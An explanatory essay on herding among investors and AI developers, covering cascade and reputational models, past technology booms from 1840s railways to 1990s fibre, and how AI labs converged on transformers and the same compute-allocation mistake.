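# Herding among AI developers and investors, and its effect on safety work

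## What herding is, and how it differs from everyone reaching the same conclusion

Herding is doing what others do because they are doing it, and giving less weight to one's own information. Economists began modeling it formally in the early 1990s, and Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) link it to the investment booms and later slumps that have often followed new technologies. It matters for AI because AI companies tend to adopt the same methods within months of one another, and investors tend to fund the same companies and kind of spending. A neutral term for this pattern is correlated adoption, which means that many parties take up the same thing at about the same time, whatever the cause.

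A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. This takes a great deal of compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips. Much of that compute is in data centres owned by hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Their spending on buildings and chips is capital expenditure, or capex. Safety work is research, testing, security and oversight meant to prevent serious harm from AI. It needs money, staff and compute that a company could instead use to make its models more capable.

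The reason companies move together matters for safety work as well as for investors. If developers all build larger models because good evidence favours doing so, they may be spending sensibly. But if most of them are following two or three early movers, the whole industry may be acting on very little evidence. In a race, a company can see the danger clearly and still gain nothing by slowing down alone.

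Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, count an investor as herding if learning what others have decided makes her switch her own decision to match theirs. They contrast this with "spurious herding", in which people with similar problems and similar information make similar decisions. We need to distinguish five causes of correlated adoption: information cascades, reputational herding, strategic complementarity, contests, and a common response to the same public evidence. Only cascades and reputational herding lead people to set aside what they know. Complementarity and contests change the value of a choice, so a company can follow its rivals while making full use of its own information.

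### How a cascade forms

An information cascade is a sequence in which each newcomer rationally ignores private evidence and follows earlier choices. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. General opinion gives restaurant A a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip, and 99 of the tips favour restaurant B. The one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person sees this, reckons that the first person's tip and her own cancel out, and follows general opinion to A. Her choice doesn't reveal her tip, so the third person faces the same calculation. All 100 end up in A, although the tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

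*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works out how often this goes wrong. To illustrate its model, imagine four developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, which decide in that order whether to adopt a new training method. Before any testing, the method is equally likely to work or not. Each developer runs a private test that gives the right answer with probability p, which is more than one half, and the tests err independently of one another. Each developer sees the earlier decisions but not the test results behind them, and flips a coin if its evidence is exactly balanced.

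Alder has only its own test to rely on. It adopts if the result is positive and declines if it is negative, so everyone can infer the result from its decision.

Suppose Alder adopts. If Birch's test is also positive, Birch adopts. If Birch's test is negative, the two results cancel and Birch flips a coin.

Suppose Birch adopts too. Cedar knows that Alder's test was positive and that Birch's probably was, though Birch may have had a negative result and adopted on a coin flip. If Cedar's own test is negative, it cancels Alder's positive one and leaves only Birch's decision as evidence. Birch is more likely to adopt a method that works than one that does not, so Cedar adopts. Cedar would also adopt if its own test were positive.

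The margin is thin when p = 0.6. If the method works, the probability of two adoptions in a row is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48. If it does not, the probability is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28. After seeing two adoptions, Cedar should put the chance that the method works at 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 63%. If its own test is negative, that chance falls to 53%, which is still above one half.

Dogwood can work this out, so it learns nothing from Cedar's decision. It is in the same position as Cedar and also adopts, as does every developer after it. The estimate an outsider could draw from their behaviour stays at 63%, however many more developers adopt.

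Had Birch declined after Alder adopted, Cedar would have known that their tests disagreed and would have started afresh with its own. A cascade begins once one choice leads the other by two. When the method works, the first two decisions start the right cascade with probability 0.48 and the wrong one with probability 0.28, and in the remaining 0.24 of cases the process starts again with the same odds. The group therefore ends in the right cascade about 63% of the time (0.48/0.76) and in the wrong one about 37% of the time (0.28/0.76). For any p, the chance of the right cascade is

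p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

A developer that ignored everyone else would be right 60% of the time, so watching the others adds only about three percentage points. If 100 developers pooled their test results and went with the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time. Most of those results stay private because a developer gains nothing by acting on its own test for the benefit of those deciding later. Banerjee calls this harm to later deciders the "herd externality". He points out that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to hide the earliest choices from the other early deciders.

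### Why a little news can break a cascade

Suppose a thousand developers have adopted the method, and a university then publishes a negative result from a test as good as their private ones. The public estimate falls from 63% to 53%. The next developer's own test can now change its decision again, since a second negative result would lower the estimate to 43% and the developer would not adopt the method. The published test has to outweigh only the small amount of evidence that started the cascade, because the later adoptions added none.

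Further disclosures tend to move people towards the right answer. With p = 0.75, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated that the thousandth person is in the right cascade 81% of the time if no public news arrives. One public signal per thousand decisions, on average, raises the figure to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. Once a cascade has begun, everybody gains from more public information. But a noisy report released before anyone has decided can do harm, because it may make the earliest decisions less informative to those who follow.

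The mere suspicion that conditions have changed can also break a cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research, describes a case in which 100 people have already chosen and there is then a 5% chance that the better option has changed. The next person goes back to relying on private evidence, and the common behaviour reverses more than 9% of the time.

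The basic model assumes an all-or-nothing choice. If companies can adjust their spending in small steps and rivals can see the amounts, each amount usually reveals something about the company's private evidence, so rivals keep learning. In share markets, buying by informed traders also raises the price, which removes much of the reason to follow them. The model therefore fits a developer choosing a training method better than it fits a trader buying listed shares.

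Cascades can persist even when everyone sees how earlier choices turned out, because a method that works can keep people from trying a better one. In an example from the survey, option a pays either 1 or −1, option b pays either 2 or −2, and everyone sees the payoff of any option that somebody has tried. If early evidence favours a, and a turns out to pay 1, the whole group may stay with it and never discover that b would have paid 2.

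### Copying to protect a reputation

Managers who invest other people's money have a different reason to imitate. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who ignore substantial private information because they care about their standing in the labour market.

In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to make the same kind of investment. Each is either able or not, and neither knows which. Able managers receive informative signals about whether the investment will pay off, while the others receive noise. The labour market judges each manager by the decision and its result. Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that able managers tend to make the same mistakes. Disagreement therefore suggests that at least one manager is working from noise, but if both invest and lose money, the loss may look like bad luck that misled two able managers. Because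 being wrong alone does more harm to a career than being wrong together, the second manager has a reason to copy the first despite contrary evidence, a behaviour known as reputational herding.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding does not require shared mistakes, because outside a special case managers with independent signals herd too. In an illustrative case, an investment gains 1 with probability 55% and otherwise loses 2, and each manager's signal is right 70% of the time. A good signal raises the first manager's estimate of success to 74%, which makes the investment worthwhile. The second manager then receives a bad signal, which cancels the good one and returns the estimate to 55%, for an expected loss of 0.35. An owner who saw both signals would not invest. The second manager does, because success is still more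 likely than failure and the market rewards managers for predicting the outcome correctly, regardless of how much they lose when they are wrong.

In the cascade model, herding does no harm when there are only two parties, because the second makes good use of everything the first one's choice can reveal. Reputational herding, however, can waste money with only two managers, so it is a serious possibility wherever a handful of executives or fund managers make very large decisions watched by the same shareholders.

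### When rivals' choices change the payoff

Strategic complementarity means that one firm's adoption raises another firm's gain from adopting. If most engineers know one set of software tools, a company that uses those tools can hire more easily, even if another set is slightly better. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues add this to the cascade model by giving each party a bonus proportional to its chosen option's existing lead. With any bonus, however small, Birch follows Alder when its own test disagrees with Alder's decision, instead of flipping a coin. Everyone else follows Alder too, so the whole group relies on a single test.

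A cascade is as easy to break after a thousand adoptions as it was after two. But when people conform because they benefit from using what others use, the conformity becomes harder to break as more people join, because the benefits grow with the number of users.

In a contest, everyone puts in effort but only one or a few win the prize. A rival's spending makes it riskier for a company to stand still, because a company that falls behind may lose the market altogether, but it does not make the company's own project more useful. Every participant may privately believe that the industry is spending too much and still match the others. A contest can therefore occur without anyone holding mistaken beliefs, and shared research into the true size of the prize, however extensive, will not necessarily end it.

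Rivals can also make adoption less attractive by bidding up the price of chips, electricity and skilled staff. These costs give companies a reason to choose different approaches. If companies still crowd together, gains from common tools become a less convincing explanation, though a cascade and a contest both remain possible.

The remaining cause involves no influence between the parties. Bikhchandani and Sharma give the example of a sudden rise in interest rates, which makes shares less attractive and leads many investors to sell some at once. Similarly, ten developers could read the same published result showing that larger models perform better and each decide to build a larger model. Bikhchandani and Sharma regard this kind of outcome as efficient because everyone is using the available evidence. But if the published result is misleading, all ten developers will be wrong even though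 none of them herded.

### What each cause predicts

Some remedies that help with one cause would do nothing for another. The table gives a simplified account of what each cause implies.

| Cause | Who moves first | After bad news | Whether secrecy matters | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | The party most confident in its own evidence; others may then rush in | A small public disclosure can reverse the whole group | Yes. Followers need to see earlier choices, and secret test results keep errors alive | Publish test results; have parties decide before they see one another's choices |
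| Reputational herding | A manager with no peer to copy, or one with little to lose | Managers hold on while their peers do, then leave together | Yes. The motive weakens if employers cannot compare managers' choices | Judge managers on their reasoning and long record; protect dissenters |
| Strategic complementarity | Whoever gains even with few other users | A large group of users stays put unless the news is severe | Secrecy slows adoption, because users gain from knowing what others use | Common standards, cheaper switching, or a coordinated move |
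| Contest | Whoever values the prize most or can pay for effort most cheaply | Spending falls if the prize shrinks; doubts about total spending alone change little | Yes. Companies hide methods and watch rivals' progress | Limits that bind all the main rivals, or a smaller gap between winning and losing |
| Common response to evidence | Whoever reads the evidence soonest | Everyone adjusts to the news separately | Hiding rivals' choices changes nothing; hiding the evidence does | None for the imitation, since there is none; better evidence if it is poor |

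The order in which companies act is weaker evidence of herding than it looks. The survey describes models in which everyone waits until the best-informed party acts, and then the rest follow at once. Competition can produce the same burst of activity when one company's announcement alarms its rivals, and so can a research result that many companies read in the same week.

Several causes can also act together. A developer might learn from a rival's choice, gain from using the same tools and fear losing customers to that rival. None of this amounts to collusion, which requires deliberate coordination, as *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) points out.

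### Why correlation cannot settle the question

If ten companies raise their spending in the same year, any of the five causes could explain it. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that data on holdings and prices can ever separate the motives for herding. Researchers can try to subtract the effect of public news and see whether any clustering remains. But any remaining clustering could come from cascades, concern for reputation, the way funds pay their managers, or news that the researchers failed to measure.

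The distinction is harder to draw in AI because a rival's product launch reveals what the rival chose to build and also gives evidence of whether it works. A developer that tries the product, finds that it works and builds something similar is learning from results, whereas one that copies the rival's budget without knowing what the money bought is much closer to the cascade model.

Better evidence comes from comparing people who have the same information about an investment but know different things about what others are doing. The economists Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Jeremy Stein tried to do this, Investment Executive reported. When fund managers in a city increased their holdings of a stock by 1%, managers at other firms in the same city increased theirs by roughly 0.2%. National news reaches managers everywhere, so a link within cities suggests word of mouth, but doesn't prove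 it, because managers in one city may also get the same local news.

In one experiment described in the 2021 survey, people chose songs to download in several separate online markets and could see what earlier visitors to their own market had chosen. Every market offered the same songs, yet the popularity rankings in different markets had little in common. If listeners had responded only to quality, the rankings should have matched closely.

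In laboratory experiments, researchers can also give participants their private signals, and so know when someone ignores one. One such experiment tested 32 financial professionals, and Hansen and Lee repeated it with four AI language models as the traders. The professionals followed other people's trades against their own signals in around 20% of decisions, while the models did so in 0 to 9%. This shows that experienced investors sometimes set their own information aside, but a trading game with known odds gives little idea of how often an AI company's board does so.

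For companies, the most useful records would be a company's private forecasts from before and after it learned of a rival's move, along with the reasons its executives gave at the time. If the forecast rises when the only news is the rival's choice, that suggests the company is learning from others. If the forecast stays the same but the budget rises, the company is more likely to be competing with the rival or worrying about its reputation. Outsiders rarely see such records, but researchers can instead randomly vary what managers hear about their competitors, as they did in 2025 and 2026 to study firms' adoption of AI.

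## Earlier technology booms that overshot, from the 1840s to 2001

For booms that ended long ago, historians can compare what promoters promised with what investors got. Such comparisons help identify overshoot, which is investment beyond the level efficient for the industry or society as a whole. Investors' losses alone do not prove overshoot, because customers may have gained more than investors lost.

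### British railways in the 1840s

British railway companies raised nearly all their money from private individuals, but they needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. As enthusiasm spread, the length of railway Parliament authorised rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, found that spending on construction peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. Share prices were already falling by then, but companies kept building because a finished line would earn at least a little.

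Investors in 1845 had the example of a railway mania in the mid-1830s, which was about half the size of the new one. It had also ended in a fall in share prices, but the lines begun then were doing well a few years later. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the earlier mania as wildly speculative yet profitable for investors. So people who heard warnings in 1845 could remember sceptics who had been wrong. The established railways also joined the new expansion, by building branches and buying other lines. They may have been imitating the newcomers or defending their territory.

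"Traffic takers" made the forecasts by counting the existing traffic on roads and canals and using it to estimate what a proposed railway would earn. Their method had worked very well in the 1830s, but it did not account for competition between railways, and it failed badly in the 1840s.

Adding up the revenue forecasts for Britain's railways would have shown that they were unrealistic. In 1845 the railways earned £6 million, a little over 1% of GDP. Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly counting on £60 million by about 1850, more than 10% of GDP and roughly what the country paid in tax. Revenue in 1852 was £15 million, partly because companies never built some of the planned lines. The figures were public and the arithmetic was simple, but almost nobody did it. Investors were preoccupied with getting the lines built.

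According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), promoters typically promised that a new line would cost £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines cost 50% to 100% more than that and brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Annual revenue was therefore between 2.5% and 5% of the construction cost, instead of the promised 10%, and the company still had to pay for running the trains out of that revenue.

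An index of railway share prices fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë and her sisters had put most of a small inheritance into railways. Her shares had originally cost £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20. They were in one of the companies run by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who had stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko argues that such fraud hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them. Well-run companies also suffered, and revenue per mile across the industry fell from £3,470 in 1845 to £2,080 in 1850.

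Britain kept the track built during the mania, and the length of line in service roughly tripled, from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,621 in 1850. Enthusiasts had imagined 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and Britain eventually reached about 24,000 in the early 1920s. But the mania also affected where the lines went, and William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles, told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that it left Britain with a very inefficient network that still causes problems today.

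### Disk drives, 1977 to 1984

Sales of Winchester drives, a type of hard disk, rose from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983, according to *Short-Term America Revisited* (Gompers and Lerner, 2003). Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, supplied much of the money for new manufacturers. Gompers and Lerner count 19 disk-drive companies that received venture capital in the early 1980s. The investor Seth Klarman puts the number at 43 for the longer period from 1977 to 1984, in a passage reprinted by Novel Investor in *speculative market myopia*.

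Venture capitalists were partly following the stock market. Two-thirds of the investments that Gompers and Lerner count came in 1982 and 1983, as the shares of listed computer hardware companies soared. Many disk-drive companies then sold shares to the public. By mid-1983, Klarman reports, twelve of them had a combined market value of more than $5 billion, almost four times the industry's sales that year.

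In *Capital Market Myopia*, the classic study of the episode, Stevenson and Sahlman argue that each investment seemed sensible in isolation but that together they were "a prescription for disaster". If 43 companies each plan to win 10% of the market, any one plan might be reasonable, but together they require 430% of it. Gompers and Lerner similarly suggest that investors in such booms value each company as if it had no competitors.

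The disk-drive investors seem to have treated rising share prices as evidence of demand and neglected the competition those prices would attract. This mistake differs from an information cascade, in which people pay close attention to earlier choices.

Sales of drives for desktop computers grew by 320% a year from 1981 to 1984, but CNN Money (1985) reported that growth for 1985 would be only about 26%, amid severe price cutting. The average listed disk-drive company had already lost 68% of its value between October 1983 and December 1984.

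Gompers and Lerner think the way venture capital works makes such excesses more likely. Funds raise money only every two or three years, and it takes years to learn whether their investments are good. When a real opportunity appears, money is slow to arrive, so the early funds earn very high returns. Those returns attract more investors, who may keep adding money after the best opportunities have gone. After the 1987 stock market crash, for example, many investors wanted to cut back, yet the flow of money into venture funds kept rising until the end of 1989.

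Computer users benefited from the bust. The number of disk-drive manufacturers fell from a peak of more than 90 in 1985 to fewer than 20 by the end of the century, while annual shipments passed 100 million drives, according to the Computer History Museum's entry for 1996. Profits remained modest. In *Capital Market Excesses and Competitive Strength*, Bygrave, Lange and colleagues (2000) recall that Sahlman and Stevenson had also worried about the effect on American competitiveness. Yet the American manufacturers Seagate and Western Digital were among the survivors in 2015.

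### Fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s

Estimates of spending on fibre vary with what they include. Odlyzko puts the cost of new long-distance fibre networks in the United States at around $100 billion. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* gives roughly $500 billion for all the networks that telecommunications companies built in the late 1990s, and says that by 2001 less than a tenth of the fibre laid in America was in use. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) reports that companies laid about 80 million miles of fibre, 85% to 95% of which was unused at the peak of the boom. These figures are rough and second-hand. They also somewhat exaggerate the waste, because a company that has already dug a trench can add spare fibre cheaply.

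The shared forecast was about internet traffic. For years, executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, told audiences that traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold each year, so a carrier that believed the claim would see little danger in building too much. Odlyzko considers this mistake more glaring than the railway investors' mistake, because a very simple calculation would have shown that demand could not support the expected profits.

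Copying among rival carriers is harder to establish. They could have overbuilt without watching one another, simply because they all believed the same faulty growth figure.

WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies collapsed, and most of the people who had financed the networks lost their money. Investors who later bought bankrupt networks for a small fraction of their cost made large profits. Goswami writes that by 2003 bandwidth had become cheap enough to support businesses that would have been unprofitable before the boom, although it took about a decade to absorb the spare capacity.

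### A boom and bust without irrational investors

Odlyzko treats the railway mania as proof that investors across a whole market can ignore the available evidence. Some economists disagree, and find that dividends, growth and risk explain how railway share prices moved in those years. In a more general model, from Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), the shares of innovative companies soar and then crash even though every investor is rational.

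The model starts with a new technology that might raise or lower productivity. Converting the whole economy to it straight away would be too risky, so a few small companies try it first and everyone learns from their results.

At this stage the small companies' shares are expensive, partly because they make up so little of anyone's wealth that investors do not demand an extra return for the risk. Uncertainty about growth also raises the price, because growth compounds. A dollar that grows by 5% a year becomes $2.65 after 20 years. If the growth rate is equally likely to be zero or 10% for the whole period, the average outcome is $3.86.

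Good results then push share prices up by raising expected profits. They also make it more likely that the rest of the economy will adopt the technology. In the model, it does so once the expected productivity gain, ψ̂, is large enough:

ψ̂ ≥ −log(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ².

Here κ is the share of capital lost in converting, γ is investors' risk aversion, σ² is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A increases with the time left for the gain to compound. The first term covers the cost of conversion, and the second compensates for the risk.

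As adoption approaches, investors find it harder to avoid the risk by spreading their money around, because a disappointment will make everyone poorer if the whole economy depends on the technology. They therefore demand a higher return, which means paying less today for the same expected profits. Eventually this outweighs the good news about productivity and share prices fall, most of all for the innovative companies.

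Investors in the model cannot see the fall coming, because they do not know whether adoption will happen. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, of which about 2% ended in adoption. Across all the histories, investors on average earned the returns they expected. The boom and bust appeared in the average only when Pástor and Veronesi selected the histories that ended in adoption. Historians make the same selection when they study only the technologies that changed the world.

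To test the model, they compared the technology-heavy NASDAQ index with the older New York and American stock exchanges from 1992 to 2005. The model predicts that, as adoption nears, technology shares should move more strongly with the rest of the market and all shares should become more volatile. NASDAQ's beta, which measures how far it tends to move when the other exchanges move by 1%, doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002. Its volatility rose from 11% in 1995 to 47% in early 2002, while that of the older exchanges rose from 8% to 21%. Productivity growth also picked up after 2002, as the model predicts. American railroad shares showed a similar pattern before the Civil War. They fell further than other shares before and during 1857, and their beta rose sharply in the 1850s and dropped soon afterwards.

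The results fit the model, but they do not rule out a mania, because volatility might also rise when investors discover they have been foolish. Pástor and Veronesi also had no independent date for when the economy adopted the internet. They inferred 2002 largely from the same market data they used to test the model.

The model is also about share prices and does not explain why companies would build far more capacity than customers could use. It assumes that investors make full use of the available information, but the railway investors of 1845 had the industry's revenue figures and did not compare them with their own plans.

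### Do booms pay for useful experiments?

Some people argue that society gains even when investors overshoot. As Harford explains the argument, successful inventors soon face imitators, so most of the benefit goes to customers, and too few people would take the risk without a mania. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. If that is typical, an investment could lose money and still be worthwhile for society. Goswami makes a similar case, citing the economist Carlota Perez, who argues that in every technological revolution finance runs ahead of productive use and so funds the technology's development.

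One part of this argument can be tested. If booms lead investors to fund experiments, start-ups funded during booms should fail more often than others but achieve more when they succeed. If booms merely lower investors' standards, even the successful start-ups should achieve less.

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) examined 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004, and followed them to the end of 2010. They classed each of the 80 quarters as active or less active by how many start-ups received their first funding in it.

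| Outcome | First funded in active quarters | First funded in less active quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Sold shares to the public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding, if the company went public | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years, if the company went public | 8.4 | 5.5 |

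The start-ups from active quarters failed more often, but those that went public were worth more and had produced more patents. The gap in value shrinks after adjusting for industry, the year of going public and other differences. With those adjustments, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf associate a move from a fairly quiet quarter to a fairly active one with a $54 million increase in value.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also checked whether money itself changed what investors chose, since exciting new technologies could both attract money and be risky. They used the amounts raised one to two years earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole, so a good period for buyout funds also brings money to venture capital, whatever the quality of the latest inventions. The pattern became stronger when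 Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf isolated this part of the funding. The method assumes that buyout fundraising does not predict how risky new inventions will be two years later.

Comparing each investor with itself at other times gave a similar result, so an influx of novices does not fully explain the pattern. Larger successes in busy periods were clearest among the most experienced investors. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that hot markets fund more radical projects as well as the usual ones.

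This is good evidence that booms fund some experiments that would otherwise struggle to find money, but it is less clear that the experiments are worth their cost. Multiplying the share of start-ups that went public by the average value of those that did gives about $38 million per start-up funded in active quarters, against $26 million in other quarters. But if the successes from active quarters were worth only $54 million more than those from other quarters, the $38 million would fall to about $25 million and the advantage would disappear. This rough calculation leaves out acquisitions, the money invested and any benefit to customers.

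The finding also applies better to some kinds of spending than others. An early investment of a few million dollars can test an untried idea. People learn much less from another disk-drive company with much the same product, or a second railway between the same two towns. Gompers and Lerner argue that venture capital does less for innovation during booms because too much money goes into a few sectors. Both findings could be true if a boom funds both unusual projects and many near-copies.

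The useful infrastructure a bubble leaves behind is weaker evidence of the bubble's benefits than it seems, because people might have built it anyway. Odlyzko says it is easy to argue that the railway mania benefited the British economy as a whole. But Quinn points out that much of Europe planned its railways centrally, so a country could get a network without a mania.

### What made the busts worse

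Debt spreads the damage beyond the people who chose to invest. In the 1840s most of the losses fell on individual shareholders, and Quinn told Harford that a bubble's collapse has limited effects when banks are not involved. The telecommunications companies had borrowed heavily, so they owed interest however much traffic their networks carried.

Specialised assets make debt more dangerous. A buried cable is of little use except to another telecommunications company. If an indebted owner has to sell it in a bust, the likely buyers are also short of money, and the price can fall far below what it cost to build. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models this kind of fire sale for AI hardware and finds that the losses grow with debt.

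When companies make independent mistakes in forecasting demand, some build too little and can take over the excess capacity of others. If they all rely on the same forecast and it is too high, they have excess capacity at the same time, which removes the buyers who might have limited the fall. The established British railways might have been natural buyers for the failing lines of the 1840s, but they had joined the expansion themselves and their own profits were falling.

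## How AI developers settled on one method, 2012 to 2022

For most of its history, AI research had several rival methods. By 2022 nearly all the leading developers were training the same kind of model in much the same way, and they had made the same mistake in allocating computing power when training most of the largest models.

### Deep learning and the chips that suited it

In the 1970s many researchers built AI by writing rules. For one medical program, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 Transformer article about rivals to today's dominant approach. Deep learning instead uses a network of simple connected units that makes predictions from examples, and an algorithm strengthens or weakens the connections to reduce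 the errors.

Researchers introduced many of the key ideas behind deep learning between the 1950s and the 1980s, but they lacked the data and computing power to use them on a large scale. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep learning system for recognising images, beat the older methods after training on only two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can look like a failure if there is no suitable machine to run it on. Hooker warns that as chips become more specialised, pursuing less popular ideas becomes more expensive.

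A method may first win such a lottery by luck, but strategic complementarity can then keep it dominant. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes how deep learning's early success attracted investment in data and computing infrastructure, which made deep learning more useful to later users. The paper also cites a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology even when society would gain from keeping a weaker alternative alive.

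The transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's large language models, also suited GPUs, which are fast because they do many calculations at once. Earlier language systems often used recurrent networks, which process text in order, so the computer needs the network's state at the 499th word to compute its state at the 500th. GPUs could not speed this up very much. A transformer compares every word with every other word, and it can make those comparisons simultaneously. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples it. On GPUs, the speed gained by making the comparisons simultaneously was worth the extra computation.

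Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their model set a record for translating English into French after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs, a small fraction of the computation used to train the best earlier systems. It also beat the previous best English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. The transformer therefore produced better translations as well as training faster, though nobody knows how it would have compared with a rival design that had its own specialised chips.

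Other developers switched gradually. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that the transformer became standard only as people confirmed its value with more and more compute, and Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, agreed. If so, developers were learning from results as well as from one another's choices.

Once most developers use transformers, chipmakers have good reason to design for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing it from left to right. But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a market for new designs.

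### How far research narrowed

Klinger and colleagues examined whether AI research had narrowed, using AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. They used software to sort the abstracts into several hundred topics, then measured diversity in three ways, each giving different weight to how papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were from each other.

On two of the measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. Some checks with other methods showed a decline, but most of the evidence points to a stall. The stall came while the field was growing very fast, with 60% of the AI papers in the collection appearing after 2018.

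Company research was narrower. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, and those with company authors were less diverse on every measure. When they compared individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published, companies were usually still less diverse, but the difference could often have been due to chance. MIT, Stanford and other leading American universities were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, so commercial pressure is at most part of the explanation.

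Companies concentrated on deep learning, the computing behind it and uses such as advertising. They published relatively little on health or on the law and ethics of AI. But they published more than their share on at least one subject that matters for safety, adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool a model.

The study measures the diversity of topics, not methods, which limits what it can show about herding. Translation and image recognition count as separate topics even if researchers use deep learning for both. Developers could therefore have converged on one method while the measured diversity of their research was still rising.

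### Why scaling looked like a safe investment

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers at OpenAI to find out what reduces loss. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Loss fell substantially and in a regular pattern as model size, data and compute increased. Changing a model's shape, such as by adding layers but making each one narrower, had little effect.

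If a model has plenty of data and trains for long enough, its loss L depends on the number of parameters N in this way:

L = (N_c/N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a drop of about 5% whether the model starts with ten million or ten billion. A similar law holds for compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times as much cuts it by about 21%. Each further improvement therefore takes a large increase in compute, but is predictable.

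A developer could train some small models, plot their losses and estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it. The results of ordinary research can't be forecast this way. Sutskever later said that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources".

Developers could use scaling laws to predict how well a model would predict text, but not which tasks it would learn to do or what customers would pay for them. A developer could therefore be confident of getting a better model and still not know whether it would earn back its cost.

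### The 300-billion-token mistake

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide training compute between model size and data. Training a transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. They recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as many tokens.

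In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested that advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models. They analysed the results in three ways, and each analysis suggested that model size and training data should grow at roughly equal rates. A developer with ten times the computing budget should therefore train a model about three times larger on about three times as many tokens.

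DeepMind's researchers attributed part of the disagreement to how the earlier experiments had assessed short training runs. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters in steps that become smaller towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule of steps for all their models, and took the loss partway through a long run as an estimate for a shorter one. A shorter run with its own small final steps would have finished with a lower loss. This made short runs look worse than they should have, and biased the estimated trend towards larger models. Most of the 2020 experiments also used much smaller models than DeepMind's.

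Hoffmann and colleagues listed the sizes and training data of the main large models of the time. The last column divides tokens by parameters.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
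| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
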